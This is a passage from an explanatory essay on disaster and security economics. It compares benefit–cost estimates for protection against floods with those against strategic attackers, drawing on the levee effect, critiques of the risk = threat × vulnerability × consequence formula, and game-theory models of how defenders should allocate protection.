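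Many owners also have too little insurance to rebuild. Losing a house is worse for them than the average loss suggests, so they should be willing to pay more than the expected saving to avoid that loss. Baylis and Boomhower put the break-even chance at 0.33% for a fairly cautious owner with insurance for two-thirds of the loss, against just under 0.39% for an owner who cares only about the average. Their estimates leave out several other savings, such as the cost of fighting large fires and of cutting off electricity on dangerous days.

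For other hazards, the estimates leave out much of the disruption because nobody has estimated it. The institute's list of open questions includes the value of business continuity plans and what to do about tens of thousands of elevators that could trap people for days after an earthquake because they lack emergency power. The uncounted benefits could be large, but that is not a reason to assume they cancel a known overestimate.

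Reviews of the wider literature leave the question open. Shreve and Kelman (2014), in *Does mitigation save?*, compiled original benefit–cost studies of disaster protection across many hazards and countries. Many of the studies found that protection pays, but the results depended heavily on the setting. In Shreve and Kelman's view, too few analysts tested how sensitive their ratios were to their assumptions, asked how long the benefits would last, or considered whether protection might do harm.

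Later work has not made the numbers easier to compare. *Ancestry, Diversity, and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* points out that even the studies of actual losses define their terms differently. One counts losses over a four-year election cycle, while others compare total spending over many years with losses in a single year. Averaging these ratios would give a precise-looking number with no clear meaning.

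### The levee effect

Protection can cause harm by changing how people behave. When a government builds a levee, the land behind it looks safer, so people build there. The next flood that gets past the levee can then destroy more. Geographers call this the levee effect.

Suppose a town has 100 houses beside a river. A flood does $100,000 of damage to each house and has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the town's expected annual loss is $200,000. A levee cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $50,000. Over the next twenty years, developers build 300 more houses behind the levee. With 400 houses, the town's expected annual loss is back to $200,000, and a flood that would have done $10 million of damage now does $40 million.

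The levee works exactly as its engineers intended, and the river hasn't changed. In the formula for expected annual loss, what has changed is V, the value at risk. How much the levee saves now depends on the comparison:

- $150,000 a year, if the analyst assumes that nobody moves in.
- Nothing, if the analyst compares the town's expected losses before the levee with its expected losses twenty years later.
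- $600,000 a year, if the analyst counts the 400 houses there today and asks what they would lose without the levee.

The last figure makes the levee look best and is the easiest to produce, because maps show today's houses. It counts 300 houses as protected by the levee, though they might have been built on higher ground if there had been no levee.

The zero is too low, however, because the newcomers presumably gain something from living there, such as cheaper land or a shorter commute. If they know the risk and bear its cost, the extra losses may be worth it to them. The problem is worse when they don't know about the risk or expect taxpayers to cover the damage.

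The best sign of the levee effect in studies of actual losses is Davlasheridze's finding that major structural projects were associated with higher hurricane damage. The projects may have induced development, but she also suggests that storms may exceed what the structures can withstand, or that governments may build more of them in places that already have more to lose. Her results can't separate these explanations, so they don't prove the levee effect.

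Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Houston's Building Codes Either* describes a study in which builders also seem to have responded to protection, with codes leading them to aim for the government's minimum instead of preparing for the weather. The Florida and California results suggest that builders don't usually respond this way, at least where the minimum is high.

Governments can limit the levee effect by controlling where people build. In Davlasheridze's draft, restricting development and buying out property were both associated with lower losses. Ostriker and Russo weigh the damage that floodplain regulation in the United States prevents, by moving construction elsewhere and by making people elevate buildings, against its cost to the housing market.

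Even when the hazard is a river, losses depend on how people respond to the protection. Analysts can allow for this response because it is slow and visible. Developers need land and permits, and houses stay where they are, so an analyst can estimate how many houses will be built behind a levee and include them in V before calculating the benefit–cost ratio.

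## Why does the calculation fail when the threat can choose its target?

Developers build behind a levee slowly and in plain view, but an attacker can respond to a new defence in an afternoon and has good reason to hide the response. The response can also change how often each place is attacked, whereas flood engineers take the frequency of floods at each place as given.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

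Analysts often describe floods and terrorism with the same formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the yearly chance that the harmful event arrives, vulnerability is the chance that it gets past the protection, and consequence is the loss if it does. FEMA's training page *Definition of Risk* calls multiplying the three a widely used approach. For the raised building beside the river, threat is 2%, vulnerability is 10% (the chance that a flood above the old floor level also reaches the new one) and consequence is $200,000, which multiply to the same $400 a year as before.

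The US Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, used the formula for terrorism too. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to check the department's methods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) breaks flood risk down roughly like this:

| Factor | What it means for a flood | Main source of error | Deeper uncertainty |
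|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | How much water the river carries, and how often | Short records of past flows | Development upstream, climate change |
| Vulnerability | How high that much water rises | Models linking flow to height | The channel may shift in an extreme flood |
| Vulnerability | Whether the levee holds at that height | Unknown soil under the levee | Future maintenance |
| Consequence | Damage to buildings on the floodplain | Imprecise records of damage by depth | Protection may attract more building |

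The last entry, the levee effect, is the only one in which protection itself changes the risk, though nothing in the threat row depends on the levee.

The committee judged the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, supported by extensive data and checked against real events. Even mature risk assessments can be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more, but engineers can estimate roughly how large the uncertainty is.

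The committee still thought threat, vulnerability and consequence were a sensible way to organise information about terrorism, but it called multiplying them "not an adequate calculation tool". The formula treats the factors as independent, but an intelligent attacker looks for places where vulnerability and consequence are both high. Making a target harder to damage therefore lowers the threat there and may raise it elsewhere. The committee found that none of the department's methods, except those for natural disasters, were yet adequate for supporting decisions.

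The National Research Council quotes a 1976 warning by Rasmussen, who had led a major US study of reactor accidents. The study assumed that failures are basically random, and Rasmussen pointed out that this assumption is not valid for deliberate human action. According to *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*, an engineering paper, American standards for the water industry still rest on the formula, although utilities have no way of knowing who their adversary is or what that adversary can do.

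### Ten sites, a river and an attacker

Suppose a company owns ten identical sites worth $200,000 each. Protecting a site costs $18,000 and stops 90% of the damage. As with the raised building, the protection lasts 50 years and the discount rate is 2.2%, so a saving of $1 a year is worth about $30 today.

If the danger is flooding and each site has a 2% chance of being destroyed each year, the company loses an average of $40,000 a year. Protecting a site saves an average of $3,600 a year, whatever the company does about the other nine.

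Now replace the river with one attacker, who makes 0.2 attacks a year (one every five years on average) and destroys whichever site is weakest. Without protection, the company again loses $40,000 a year. Its loss records would look the same in both cases, with one site gone every five years or so, and nobody could tell from them which kind of hazard it faced. The difference appears only when the company starts protecting sites:

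| Sites protected | Cost | Yearly saving against floods | Yearly saving against the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18,000 | $3,600 | $0 |
| 5 | $90,000 | $18,000 | $0 |
| 9 | $162,000 | $32,400 | $0 |
| 10 | $180,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |

With nine sites protected, the attacker goes to the tenth and the company still loses $40,000 a year. Once the tenth is protected too, each attack does only $20,000 of damage and the yearly loss falls to $4,000. The last $18,000 of spending appears to return 60 to one and the first $162,000 nothing, but protecting the tenth site is worth that much only because the other nine are already protected. The complete programme returns 6.0 to one against either hazard. Applying that ratio to half the programme would be badly wrong, because the attacker could still choose an unprotected site.

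A company with only $90,000 does better to spread it across the ten sites. If half the spending on a site buys half the protection, $9,000 per site stops 45% of the damage at each and saves $18,000 a year, whether the threat is floods or the attacker. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved a general version of this problem in *Nature plays with dice*, also assuming that protection rises in proportion to spending. They found that a defender facing chance events should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Neither strategy matches the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

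### When some sites are worth more than others

Identical sites are the worst case for a defender who can't afford to protect them all. Suppose instead that the ten sites are worth $200,000, $180,000, and so on down to $20,000. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, so they always strike the most valuable site.

An analyst with good records would estimate a 20% yearly chance of attack at that site and none elsewhere. Protection prevents 90% of an expected yearly loss of $40,000, so the analyst would forecast savings of $36,000 a year and a benefit–cost ratio of 60.

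But once the company protects the site, an attack there would do only $20,000 of damage, so the attacker moves to the $180,000 site. The company's yearly loss falls from $40,000 to $36,000, a saving of $4,000, and the benefit–cost ratio is 6.7.

The forecast was nine times too high, but the protection was still worth $120,000, nearly seven times its cost. A manager who believed the forecast would have paid up to about $1.1 million for it, while one who concluded that hardening is pointless because attackers adapt would have turned it down.

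The company's gain depends on the gap in value between the best target and the next best. At these prices, protecting the top site pays for itself if the next one is worth at least about $3,000 less. If the company protects its sites in order of value, starting with the highest, each of the first nine saves another $4,000 a year. Protecting the $180,000 site first would save nothing, because the attacker would still strike the $200,000 one. Against a flood with the same 2% chance everywhere, protecting the $180,000 site would save $3,240 a year regardless of the order.

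The error in the forecast would also be hard to detect. Someone who revisited the protected site ten years later would probably find that the attacks there had stopped, and might credit the protection with saving the full $40,000 a year. But the loss has moved to a neighbour, so any study of whether real attackers behave this way has to count the neighbours' losses as well.

### What the formula leaves out

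The multiplication gives correct answers in this example if the analyst uses the right numbers. Before protection, the threat is 0.2 at the first site and zero at the second. Afterwards, it is zero at the first and 0.2 at the second. The mistake is to keep using the old threat values after protection, and the formula provides no way to work out the new ones.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, lists several related faults. The formula leaves out correlations between its factors, the risks it produces can't simply be added together, and scores based on it don't show how best to divide a budget. The three numbers are also subjective and ambiguous. Cox proposes instead that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence with that response in mind, an approach that game theorists develop formally.

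The department's own scoring system had a version of this problem. Experts gave each facility points for its fences, gates, guards and other protections, then averaged the scores across a region. In a demonstration with invented data for downtown Chicago, hardening raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, which was described to the committee as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The National Research Council objected that nobody could say what had fallen by 31%, and that errors of 20% either way could reverse the result. Even a precise average would be misleading when attackers can choose their target. A company that protects nine of its ten identical sites has a much better average score, but it suffers the same losses as before if the attacker switches to the tenth.

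### Other ways to respond

Changing target is the simplest response, but attackers can also change their method. Brown, Carlyle and Wood's *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* gives an example with three possible attacks, each of which would do 10 units of damage. One defence costs 2 units and cuts the damage from the second attack to 5 and from the third to 7, but does nothing about the first. Another costs 3 and cuts the damage from the three attacks to 6, 8 and 7 respectively.

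An analyst who gives each attack a fixed one-in-three chance would calculate that the cheaper defence saves 2.7 units on average and the more expensive one saves 3, so the cheaper one appears to have the better benefit–cost ratio. But an attacker who can see the cheaper defence will choose the first method and still do 10 units of damage, so that defence is worth nothing, leaving aside any help that reaches victims after the attack. The more expensive defence limits the damage to 8 units. Brown and colleagues expect attackers to see the defence because governments can't hide spending on this scale from taxpayers, and so can't hide it from terrorists.

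Some attackers wait. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe one who strikes only on a day when the chance of success is high enough. Suppose a $1 million building has a guard half the time. An attack succeeds 10% of the time when the guard is there and 90% of the time otherwise, so the average vulnerability is 50%. With a 10% yearly chance of attack, the formula gives a risk of $50,000 a year. A second building of the same value, with the same threat and a constant vulnerability of 60%, scores $60,000 and so looks like the bigger problem. But if the attacker comes only when the guard is away, the first building's true risk is 10% × 90% × $1 million, or $90,000, and the ranking is the wrong way round. In statistical terms, the formula leaves out the covariance:

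Average of (threat × vulnerability) = average threat × average vulnerability + covariance of the two

For weather the covariance is usually small, because storms don't wait for the guard to go home.

An attacker can also put in more effort. In the example of ten identical sites, protecting all of them saves $36,000 a year. If the attacker brings heavier equipment and the protection now stops only half the damage, the saving falls to $20,000 and the benefit–cost ratio falls from 6.0 to about 3.3. But if the extra effort doubles the attacker's preparation time, so that there are 0.1 attacks a year instead of 0.2, the company loses only $10,000 a year, which makes the saving $30,000 and the ratio about 5.0. A defence that the attacker can beat may still be worth a lot if beating it takes a lot of time or money.

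Finally, attackers can do research. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, each of which would kill a million people if it worked. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting deaths from a successful attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000 for either plan. If the attacker has to choose without learning more, B is the obvious choice. Defending heavily against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for splitting the defence.

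Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes and the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which works 30% of the time. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence saves 576,000:

(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

The defender's information is the same in both cases. Only the attacker's has changed, and that is enough to change the best defence.

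This example was part of an argument with Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the use of expert probabilities for terrorism. They held that these probabilities depend on what the experts know, just as they do for natural hazards, and Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out probabilities altogether. An analyst could still estimate a range of attack probabilities for each defence and choose a defence that does tolerably well across the range, which is close to what Brown and Cox recommend. But the analyst can't estimate the threat once and keep using that number after the defences change.

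### The attacker's best remaining option

Against a river, the yearly saving is a sum over sites:

Saving = sum over sites of (chance of a flood × loss prevented at that site)

Against an attacker who picks the most damaging option, the sum gives way to a comparison of two maximums:

Saving = attacks per year × (loss from the best option before − loss from the best option after)

The benefit of a defence is the fall in the value of the attacker's best remaining option, where an option is any combination of target, method, timing and effort. For the unequal sites, that value falls from $200,000 to $180,000, which at 0.2 attacks a year gives the $4,000 saving. For the identical sites, it doesn't fall until the tenth site is protected.

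Protecting all ten identical sites may also persuade the attacker to give up because the remaining $20,000 of damage isn't worth the trouble. The company would then save the full $40,000 a year, more than the $36,000 that the flood calculation predicts. The National Research Council warns that analysts overstate what a defence achieves if they forget that terrorists can switch targets or methods, and understate it if they forget deterrence.

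The rule is exact only if the attacker ranks targets by how much the defender would lose. Suppose the company protects the attacker's first choice, a landmark that would cost $60,000 to repair. If the attacker's second choice is the $200,000 site, the company's expected loss rises from $12,000 a year to $40,000, even though the attacker is also worse off. Raising a house above flood level can't backfire in this way, because a flood doesn't switch targets in response.

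The rule also assumes a capacity-limited attacker, one who can strike only some of the available targets. If an attacker can hit all ten sites at once, protecting one prevents 90% of the loss there and diverts no attacks to the others, much as it would with a river that floods all ten.

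## What do game-theory models say protection is worth?

The benefit of a defence depends on the attacker's best remaining option, so a defender has to work out how the attacker will respond before deciding what to buy. The usual tool for this is game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on each other. In most models of protection, the defender first spends money on sites, then the attacker sees the result and responds. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible spending plan and chooses the plan with the smallest total of losses and costs.

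### A storm and a terrorist at the same site

*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) puts both threats into one model. The defender can spend d₁ protecting a site against terrorists and d₂ protecting it against natural disasters. The attacker chooses how much effort, a, to put into an attack.

The attacker maximises: P₁(a, d₁) × gain from damage − cost of effort

The defender minimises: [P₁(a, d₁) + P₂(d₂)] × loss from damage + cost of protection

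P₁ is the chance that an attack damages the site and P₂ is the chance that a disaster does. (Adding them is approximately right when both are below about 10%.) The attacker's effort raises P₁ and protection lowers it, both with diminishing returns.

The disaster term depends only on what the defender spends. The terrorism term also depends on the attacker's effort, which responds to the spending, so an extra dollar has two effects:

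dP₁/dd₁ = ∂P₁/∂d₁ + (∂P₁/∂a) × (da/dd₁)

Protection has a direct effect, which is to make the same attack less likely to work. It also has an indirect effect, because the attacker may respond by trying harder or giving up. An analyst who treats terrorism like a storm counts only the direct effect.

Zhuang and Bier illustrate this with P₁ = a / (10(a + d₁ + c)), where c is the security the site has to begin with. If each unit of effort costs the attacker one unit, the attacker's best effort is

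a = √(G(d₁ + c)/10) − (d₁ + c)

where G is the gain from damaging the site, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With c = 1 and G = 500, it gives these results:

| Protection | Attacker's effort | Chance of damage | Chance of damage if effort had stayed at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 10.1 | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 24 | 10.4 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
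| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

Up to 11.5 units, more protection makes the attacker try harder, because the site is valuable enough to justify the extra effort. Beyond that the attacker's effort falls, and at 49 units the attacker gives up. An analyst who assumed constant effort would overstate the benefit of the first 11.5 units by about half and understate the benefit of buying all 49.

For a less attractive site, where G is between 10 and 40 times c, protection reduces the attacker's effort from the first dollar, so the storm-style calculation always understates the value of protection. If G is below 10 times c, nobody would attack the site even without protection, so protecting it against terrorists is a waste of money. Whether the storm-style calculation overstates or understates the value of protection therefore depends on how much the attacker wants the target.

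### A second target changes the answer for the first

Zhuang and Bier then add another site. They also make effort and protection increasingly expensive, so that the total cost to each side is the square of what it spends. Damage to site 1 would cost the defender 200, and damage to site 2 would cost 150. The attacker would gain 100 from damaging site 1 and 3,000 from damaging site 2. In this example neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The results, rounded, are:

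| | Site 1 on its own | Site 1 when site 2 exists | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's effort | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Protection against terrorism | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Protection against disaster | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

When site 1 is the only target, the defender spends its money on stopping terrorists. When site 2 is added, the attacker puts five units of effort there. At that level, another unit of effort costs the attacker slightly more than 10, but the first unit at site 1 would earn only 10, so the attacker leaves site 1 alone. With no attack to prevent at site 1, the defender switches to protecting it against disasters, even though the storms and the building haven't changed.

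The same effect weakens hardening when there are many similar targets. Take the company with identical $200,000 sites and one attack every five years, and suppose that it protects every site. The saving is $36,000 a year, worth about $1.1 million over 50 years, however many sites there are, because the attacker still strikes only once every five years. But the cost rises by $18,000 with every site:

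| Number of sites, all protected | Cost | Ratio against the attacker | Ratio against floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $180,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | $540,000 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 60 | $1,080,000 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | $1,800,000 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Each additional riverside site has its own floods, so protecting it brings additional savings, whereas an additional site for an attacker to choose from only raises the total cost of protection.

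Zhuang and Bier conclude that hardening targets becomes less worthwhile as the number of targets grows, which makes protection against natural disasters relatively more attractive. They say the same of all-hazards measures, which reduce losses from accidents, natural events and deliberate attacks. They suggest that the Department of Homeland Security, which funded the research, may have been wrong to emphasize terrorism over natural disasters. They exempt intelligence and border security from this criticism.

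In the model, each unit of spending protects against either terrorism or disasters, never both, so the argument for all-hazards measures goes beyond what the model covers.

### An attacker who can strike everywhere

An attacker who moves from one site to another must be unable, or unwilling, to attack both. Zhuang and Bier show what happens without that limit. They assume that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, and that each unit of effort or protection costs the same however much they buy. The attacker's total payoff is then a sum over sites:

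Sum over sites of [P₁(effort at the site, protection at the site) × gain from the site − b × effort at the site]

Here b is the cost of a unit of effort. The attacker's effort at each site appears only in the term for that site, so the attacker can choose it without considering the other sites. The defender's problem separates in the same way, so the game over many sites becomes a set of separate single-site games.

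This result depends on the assumption that effort never becomes scarcer, so an attack on one site uses up nothing the attacker needs for another. In the two-site example with squared costs, effort at site 2 raised the cost of effort at site 1, which is why the attacker stayed away from site 1.

The ten identical sites show how much depends on this. Suppose the company protects five of them for $90,000. Suppose also that the attacker runs campaigns that hit several sites at once, and that larger campaigns are rarer, so that without protection the company always loses an average of $40,000 a year:

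| Sites hit in each campaign | Years between campaigns | Yearly saving from protecting five sites | Benefit–cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $0 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | $0 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | $6,000 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 40 | $13,500 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50 | $18,000 | 6.0 |

An attacker who can hit up to five sites chooses the five unprotected ones. Protection starts to reduce losses when the attacker can hit more sites than the company has left unprotected. It is worth as much as flood protection when the attacker can hit every site, because it then can't divert attacks to sites that would otherwise have been spared.

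The attacker may still change how much effort it puts into each site. If it brings heavier equipment, as in the earlier example, the benefit–cost ratio falls from 6.0 to 3.3. If it decides that the protected sites aren't worth attacking, the ratio rises to 6.7. In both cases the return from protecting one site is the same whether or not the others are protected, so the company could sensibly protect only a few sites.

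Some attackers may care about risk as well as the average payoff. Zhuang and Bier prove that an attacker who likes risk may attack two sites together even though neither would be worth attacking alone. They suggest this may help explain why the September 11 terrorists chose four targets at once. Protecting one site against such an attacker could make the whole plan unattractive and so save the other site too, instead of displacing the attack onto it.

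### Dividing a fixed budget

The political scientist Robert Powell studied how a government should divide a limited budget. In a 2006 working paper, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run*, he argued that the Department of Homeland Security's approach did not treat terrorists as fully strategic and could therefore put significant amounts of money in the wrong places. His *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) sets out the best allocations in several situations.

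The basic model has separate sites, where money spent at one does nothing to strengthen another, but the sites are still linked through the attacker. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), who study how a government's protective spending affects where terrorists strike, explain that in Powell's model extra spending at one site lowers the expected loss there but raises it at the alternatives. The defender has to balance the two effects, starting with the attacker's best option and working down.

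The ten unequal sites, worth $200,000, $180,000 and so on down to $20,000, show what this involves. If half the money buys half the protection, the company can start with the most valuable site and strengthen it until an attack there would do no more damage than an attack on the second. It then strengthens both until they match the third, and continues until the money runs out. About $35,400 is enough to bring the worst possible attack down to $100,000:

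| Site value | Damage stopped | Spending | Damage an attack would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $180,000 | 44% | $8,900 | $100,000 |
| $160,000 | 38% | $7,500 | $100,000 |
| $140,000 | 29% | $5,700 | $100,000 |
| $120,000 | 17% | $3,300 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 or less | 0% | $0 | The site's full value |

At 0.2 attacks a year, this saves $20,000 a year, a benefit–cost ratio of about 17. Spending almost the same amount to fully protect the top two sites would save only $8,000 a year, a ratio of 6.7, because the attacker would move to the $160,000 site. Golany and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

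Powell's later paper, *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009), proves that a defender who moves first should always minimise the attacker's best payoff, even when the two sides value the sites differently. If this leaves several sites equally attractive to the attacker, the attacker in equilibrium strikes the one whose loss hurts the defender least.

Partial protection helps when fully protecting a landmark would send the attacker to a site where the company would lose more. Suppose the attacker values success at a $60,000 landmark twice as much as success at a $200,000 site. The company can harden the landmark until an attack there has just over half its former chance of success. The attacker still prefers the landmark, and the company's expected loss per attack falls from $60,000 to just over $30,000. Any further money has to go to both sites together, or the attacker will switch to the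 $200,000 site. The problem remains when protection can be bought only in large increments.

### Spending that protects every site

Powell also considers a government that can spend on border defence, intelligence or operations against terrorist groups. Success there protects every site at once.

A company with ten identical sites and one attack every five years saves nothing by spending $90,000 to harden five of them. Spending the same amount on intelligence that stops a quarter of all attacks saves $10,000 a year, a benefit–cost ratio of 3.3. The intelligence breaks even if it stops only 7.5% of attacks. But each kind of protection reduces the savings from the other. Once the company has hardened all ten sites, an attack does only $20,000 of damage, so stopping a quarter of attacks saves $1,000 a year. An analyst who calculates the two savings separately and adds them will count some avoided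 losses twice.

It is hard to know how many attacks the intelligence would stop. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, note that officials find it fairly easy to choose which targets to harden, but harder to compare hardening with measures such as reducing the chance that weapons cross the border. Terrorists can also respond to border defence, for example by recruiting people or buying materials inside the country. Broad protection keeps its value only to the extent that it makes every route to an attack harder.

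Threats can also be partly strategic. Powell's example is disease, which may come from a bioterror attack or a natural outbreak. Suppose half of the company's $40,000 yearly loss comes from accidental fires, which strike all ten sites equally, and the other half from an arsonist who picks the weakest site. Fireproofing five sites for $90,000 saves $9,000 a year in accidental fires and nothing from arson. The benefit–cost ratio is 3.0, half of what it would be if all the fires were accidents. Fireproofing all ten sites raises it to 6.0. So if a protection works against both parts of a mixed threat, its savings from accidents alone give a minimum value, which can be calculated without forecasting what the arsonist will do.

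### Sites that are better left alone

Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson published a model in 2007 of a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, describes it in plain terms. The attacker can strike one site and chooses the one whose value to the attacker, multiplied by the chance of success, is highest. The defender knows how much losing each site would hurt, but has only a probability distribution for the attacker's values.

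One result is that a site can be too secure. Imagine two sites, worth $20,000 and $100,000 to the defender, and an attack on the larger one that would succeed half the time. Suppose the attacker could value each site at anything between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely. Here is what happens as the defender changes the security of the small site:

| Chance that an attack on the small site succeeds | Chance that the attacker chooses it | Expected loss from an attack on either site |
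|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $45,200 |
| 50% | 50% | $30,000 |
| 80% | 69% | $26,600 |
| 100% | 75% | $27,500 |

Cutting the attacker's chance of success at the small site from 50% to 10% raises the expected loss by half, even if the extra security is free, because it sends the attacker to the site the defender values most. Leaving the small site wide open is almost as good as the best choice.

Bier also finds that the defender may do best to leave a site undefended even when an attack there would certainly succeed. This is more likely when money is short and the sites differ a lot in value. She applies the argument to American terrorism grants, which at the time guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the total, so that Wyoming received more per person than New York. A programme meant for the highest-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. In the model, spending of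 this kind can be worse than not spending the money, because it makes attacks on the big cities more likely. The effect is probably small in practice, since few terrorists were choosing between New York and Wyoming, so waste is a more convincing objection to the grants.

Cheap deterrence may be possible when hardening isn't. Bier's model includes the attacker's opportunity cost, which is whatever the attacker gives up by attacking, such as foreign aid or freedom from retaliation. The attacker attacks only if the expected value of doing so is higher than that cost. Raising a low opportunity cost makes hardening more valuable, because a small drop in the chance of success may then be enough to deter the attack. When the opportunity cost is high, attacks are rare and hardening is less valuable.

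### Protection that moves the risk next door

The models so far assume that one defender pays for all protection and bears every loss. When each site has its own owner, an owner can gain from buying protection that is worthless to society as a whole.

Suppose ten owners each have one of the identical $200,000 sites. With no protection, each expects to lose $4,000 a year. If one owner spends $18,000 on protection, that owner avoids the entire loss, for a private benefit–cost ratio of 6.7. The attacker turns to the other nine, whose expected losses rise to about $4,440 a year each. Total expected losses are unchanged, and the other owners have a stronger reason to protect themselves.

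With 100 owners the result can be much worse. Protection costs $18,000 and would save the first buyer only $400 a year, worth about $12,000, so nobody starts. But if 34 owners protect their sites for another reason, such as a contract requirement, each of the other 66 expects to lose enough to justify buying protection too. Each further purchase makes protection more worthwhile for the remaining owners. Eventually all 100 have it, and they have spent $1.8 million to save $1.1 million, even though buying is each owner's best choice given what the others do.

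Bier calls this a security race and notes that a single decision-maker would spend less and lose less in total. She suggests that stricter security at the US Postal Service may have moved some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. According to Mathews and Lowenberg, Cadigan and Schmitt found the same overspending in laboratory experiments.

In 2005 the economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani argued that part of the case for government subsidies to terrorism insurance is that cheap insurance discourages owners from protecting themselves in ways that push terrorists towards their neighbours. People usually criticise insurance for making owners careless. Bier adds that an insurer covering many buildings bears more of the losses that protection shifts from one building to another, so its incentives are closer to society's.

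Some private protection helps the neighbours instead of harming them. A company that keeps viruses off its computers also stops them from spreading to others. Owners then tend to spend too little because they can rely on everyone else's protection. So the case for subsidising security depends on whether it stops attacks or diverts them to others.

### Whether to show the defences

Zhuang and Bier, and Bier in separate work, conclude that a defender generally does better by letting the attacker see the defences. A defender who moves first, in view of the attacker, can always choose the same protection as under secrecy, so moving first can't leave the defender worse off if the attacker has a single best response. It can also leave the defender much better off.

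In an example with the same damage formula as before and c = 1, a site is worth 25 to the attacker and 500 to the defender. If the attacker can't see the protection, the defender spends about 1.3 and still expects to lose about 2.4, for a total of about 3.6. If the attacker can see it, the defender spends 1.5, which deters the attack, so the total is 1.5. Hidden protection can't deter completely in this model, because if the attacker were sure to stay away, the defender would have no reason to pay for protection, and the attacker could infer that the site was unprotected.

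The result depends on protection being available in any amount. Bier gives the example of air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights. A marshal can't be divided among several planes, so the government does better to hide which flights have one. The same is true of the ten identical sites. If the company openly protects five of them, it saves nothing. If the attacker can't tell which five are protected, half of the attacks land on protected sites and the company saves $18,000 a year, the same amount it would save against floods.

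Attackers may also learn from visible spending. In Powell (2007), *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, only the defender knows which sites are weak. Extra money for a weak site protects it but also lets the attacker infer that it is weak. When weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, the defender generally does best by spending as if it didn't know which sites were weak. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) interpret this as a form of secrecy. If weak sites are easier to improve, it may be worth fixing them even though the attacker will notice.

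Announcing strong security can also attract some attackers. Bier mentions hackers who take pride in breaking into well-defended systems. She adds that companies can mislead thieves with decoy computers that appear to hold valuable data. She thinks publicity about defences is sometimes valuable and that secrecy and deception still have a place, which is a much weaker claim than the theorem.

### How much depends on the assumptions

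Zhuang and Bier assume that each side knows what the other wants. This matters because the best defence depends on the attacker's values more than one might expect. In Mathews and Lowenberg's model, a government that knows which site the terrorist prefers should protect that site more heavily, even if it values the other site more. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, estimate the attacker's priorities from experts' rankings, so their results depend on how well the experts judge those priorities.

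Levelling the damage across sites partly protects the company if it guesses wrong about what the attacker wants. After it spends its $35,400 on the unequal sites, no single attack can cost it more than $100,000. But the spending saves nothing if the attacker was always going to strike the $100,000 site for some private reason.

The models also assume an attacker who sees every defence and always finds the best response. Real attackers miss things, lack the skills for some methods, or care about one target for personal reasons. If an attacker picks among ten identical sites at random, planners can treat the threat like a flood, and protecting five of the sites saves $18,000 a year. That saving disappears if the attacker knows which sites are protected and attacks one of the others. For a partial programme like this one, assuming a rational attacker therefore gives the low end of the range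 of savings.

Having several attackers complicates deterrence most. In Zhuang and Bier's formula, the protection needed to make an attacker give up is G/10 − c, which is 1.5 units for an attacker who would gain 25 and 49 units for one who would gain 500. A defence that stops the first may lead the second to try harder. Stopping every attack requires enough protection to deter the most determined attacker, and the defender may not know that this attacker exists.

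Zhuang and Bier intend their results to be mainly qualitative, because the necessary quantities are hard to estimate and real systems have many more parts. They chose the formula behind the table of effort and damage as an illustration and did not base it on data, so the figure of 49 units has no meaning outside the example. They call diminishing returns to effort and protection crucial to their analysis, but acknowledge that some defences do little until the defender has spent a minimum amount.

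Across these examples, the return from protecting five of the ten identical sites ranges from zero to 6.7, even when the protection works as its makers promise. A real programme's return depends on how many sites the attacker can strike, how much they can see and how willing they are to go elsewhere, all of which must be determined from evidence.

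## Do real attackers move to what is left unprotected?

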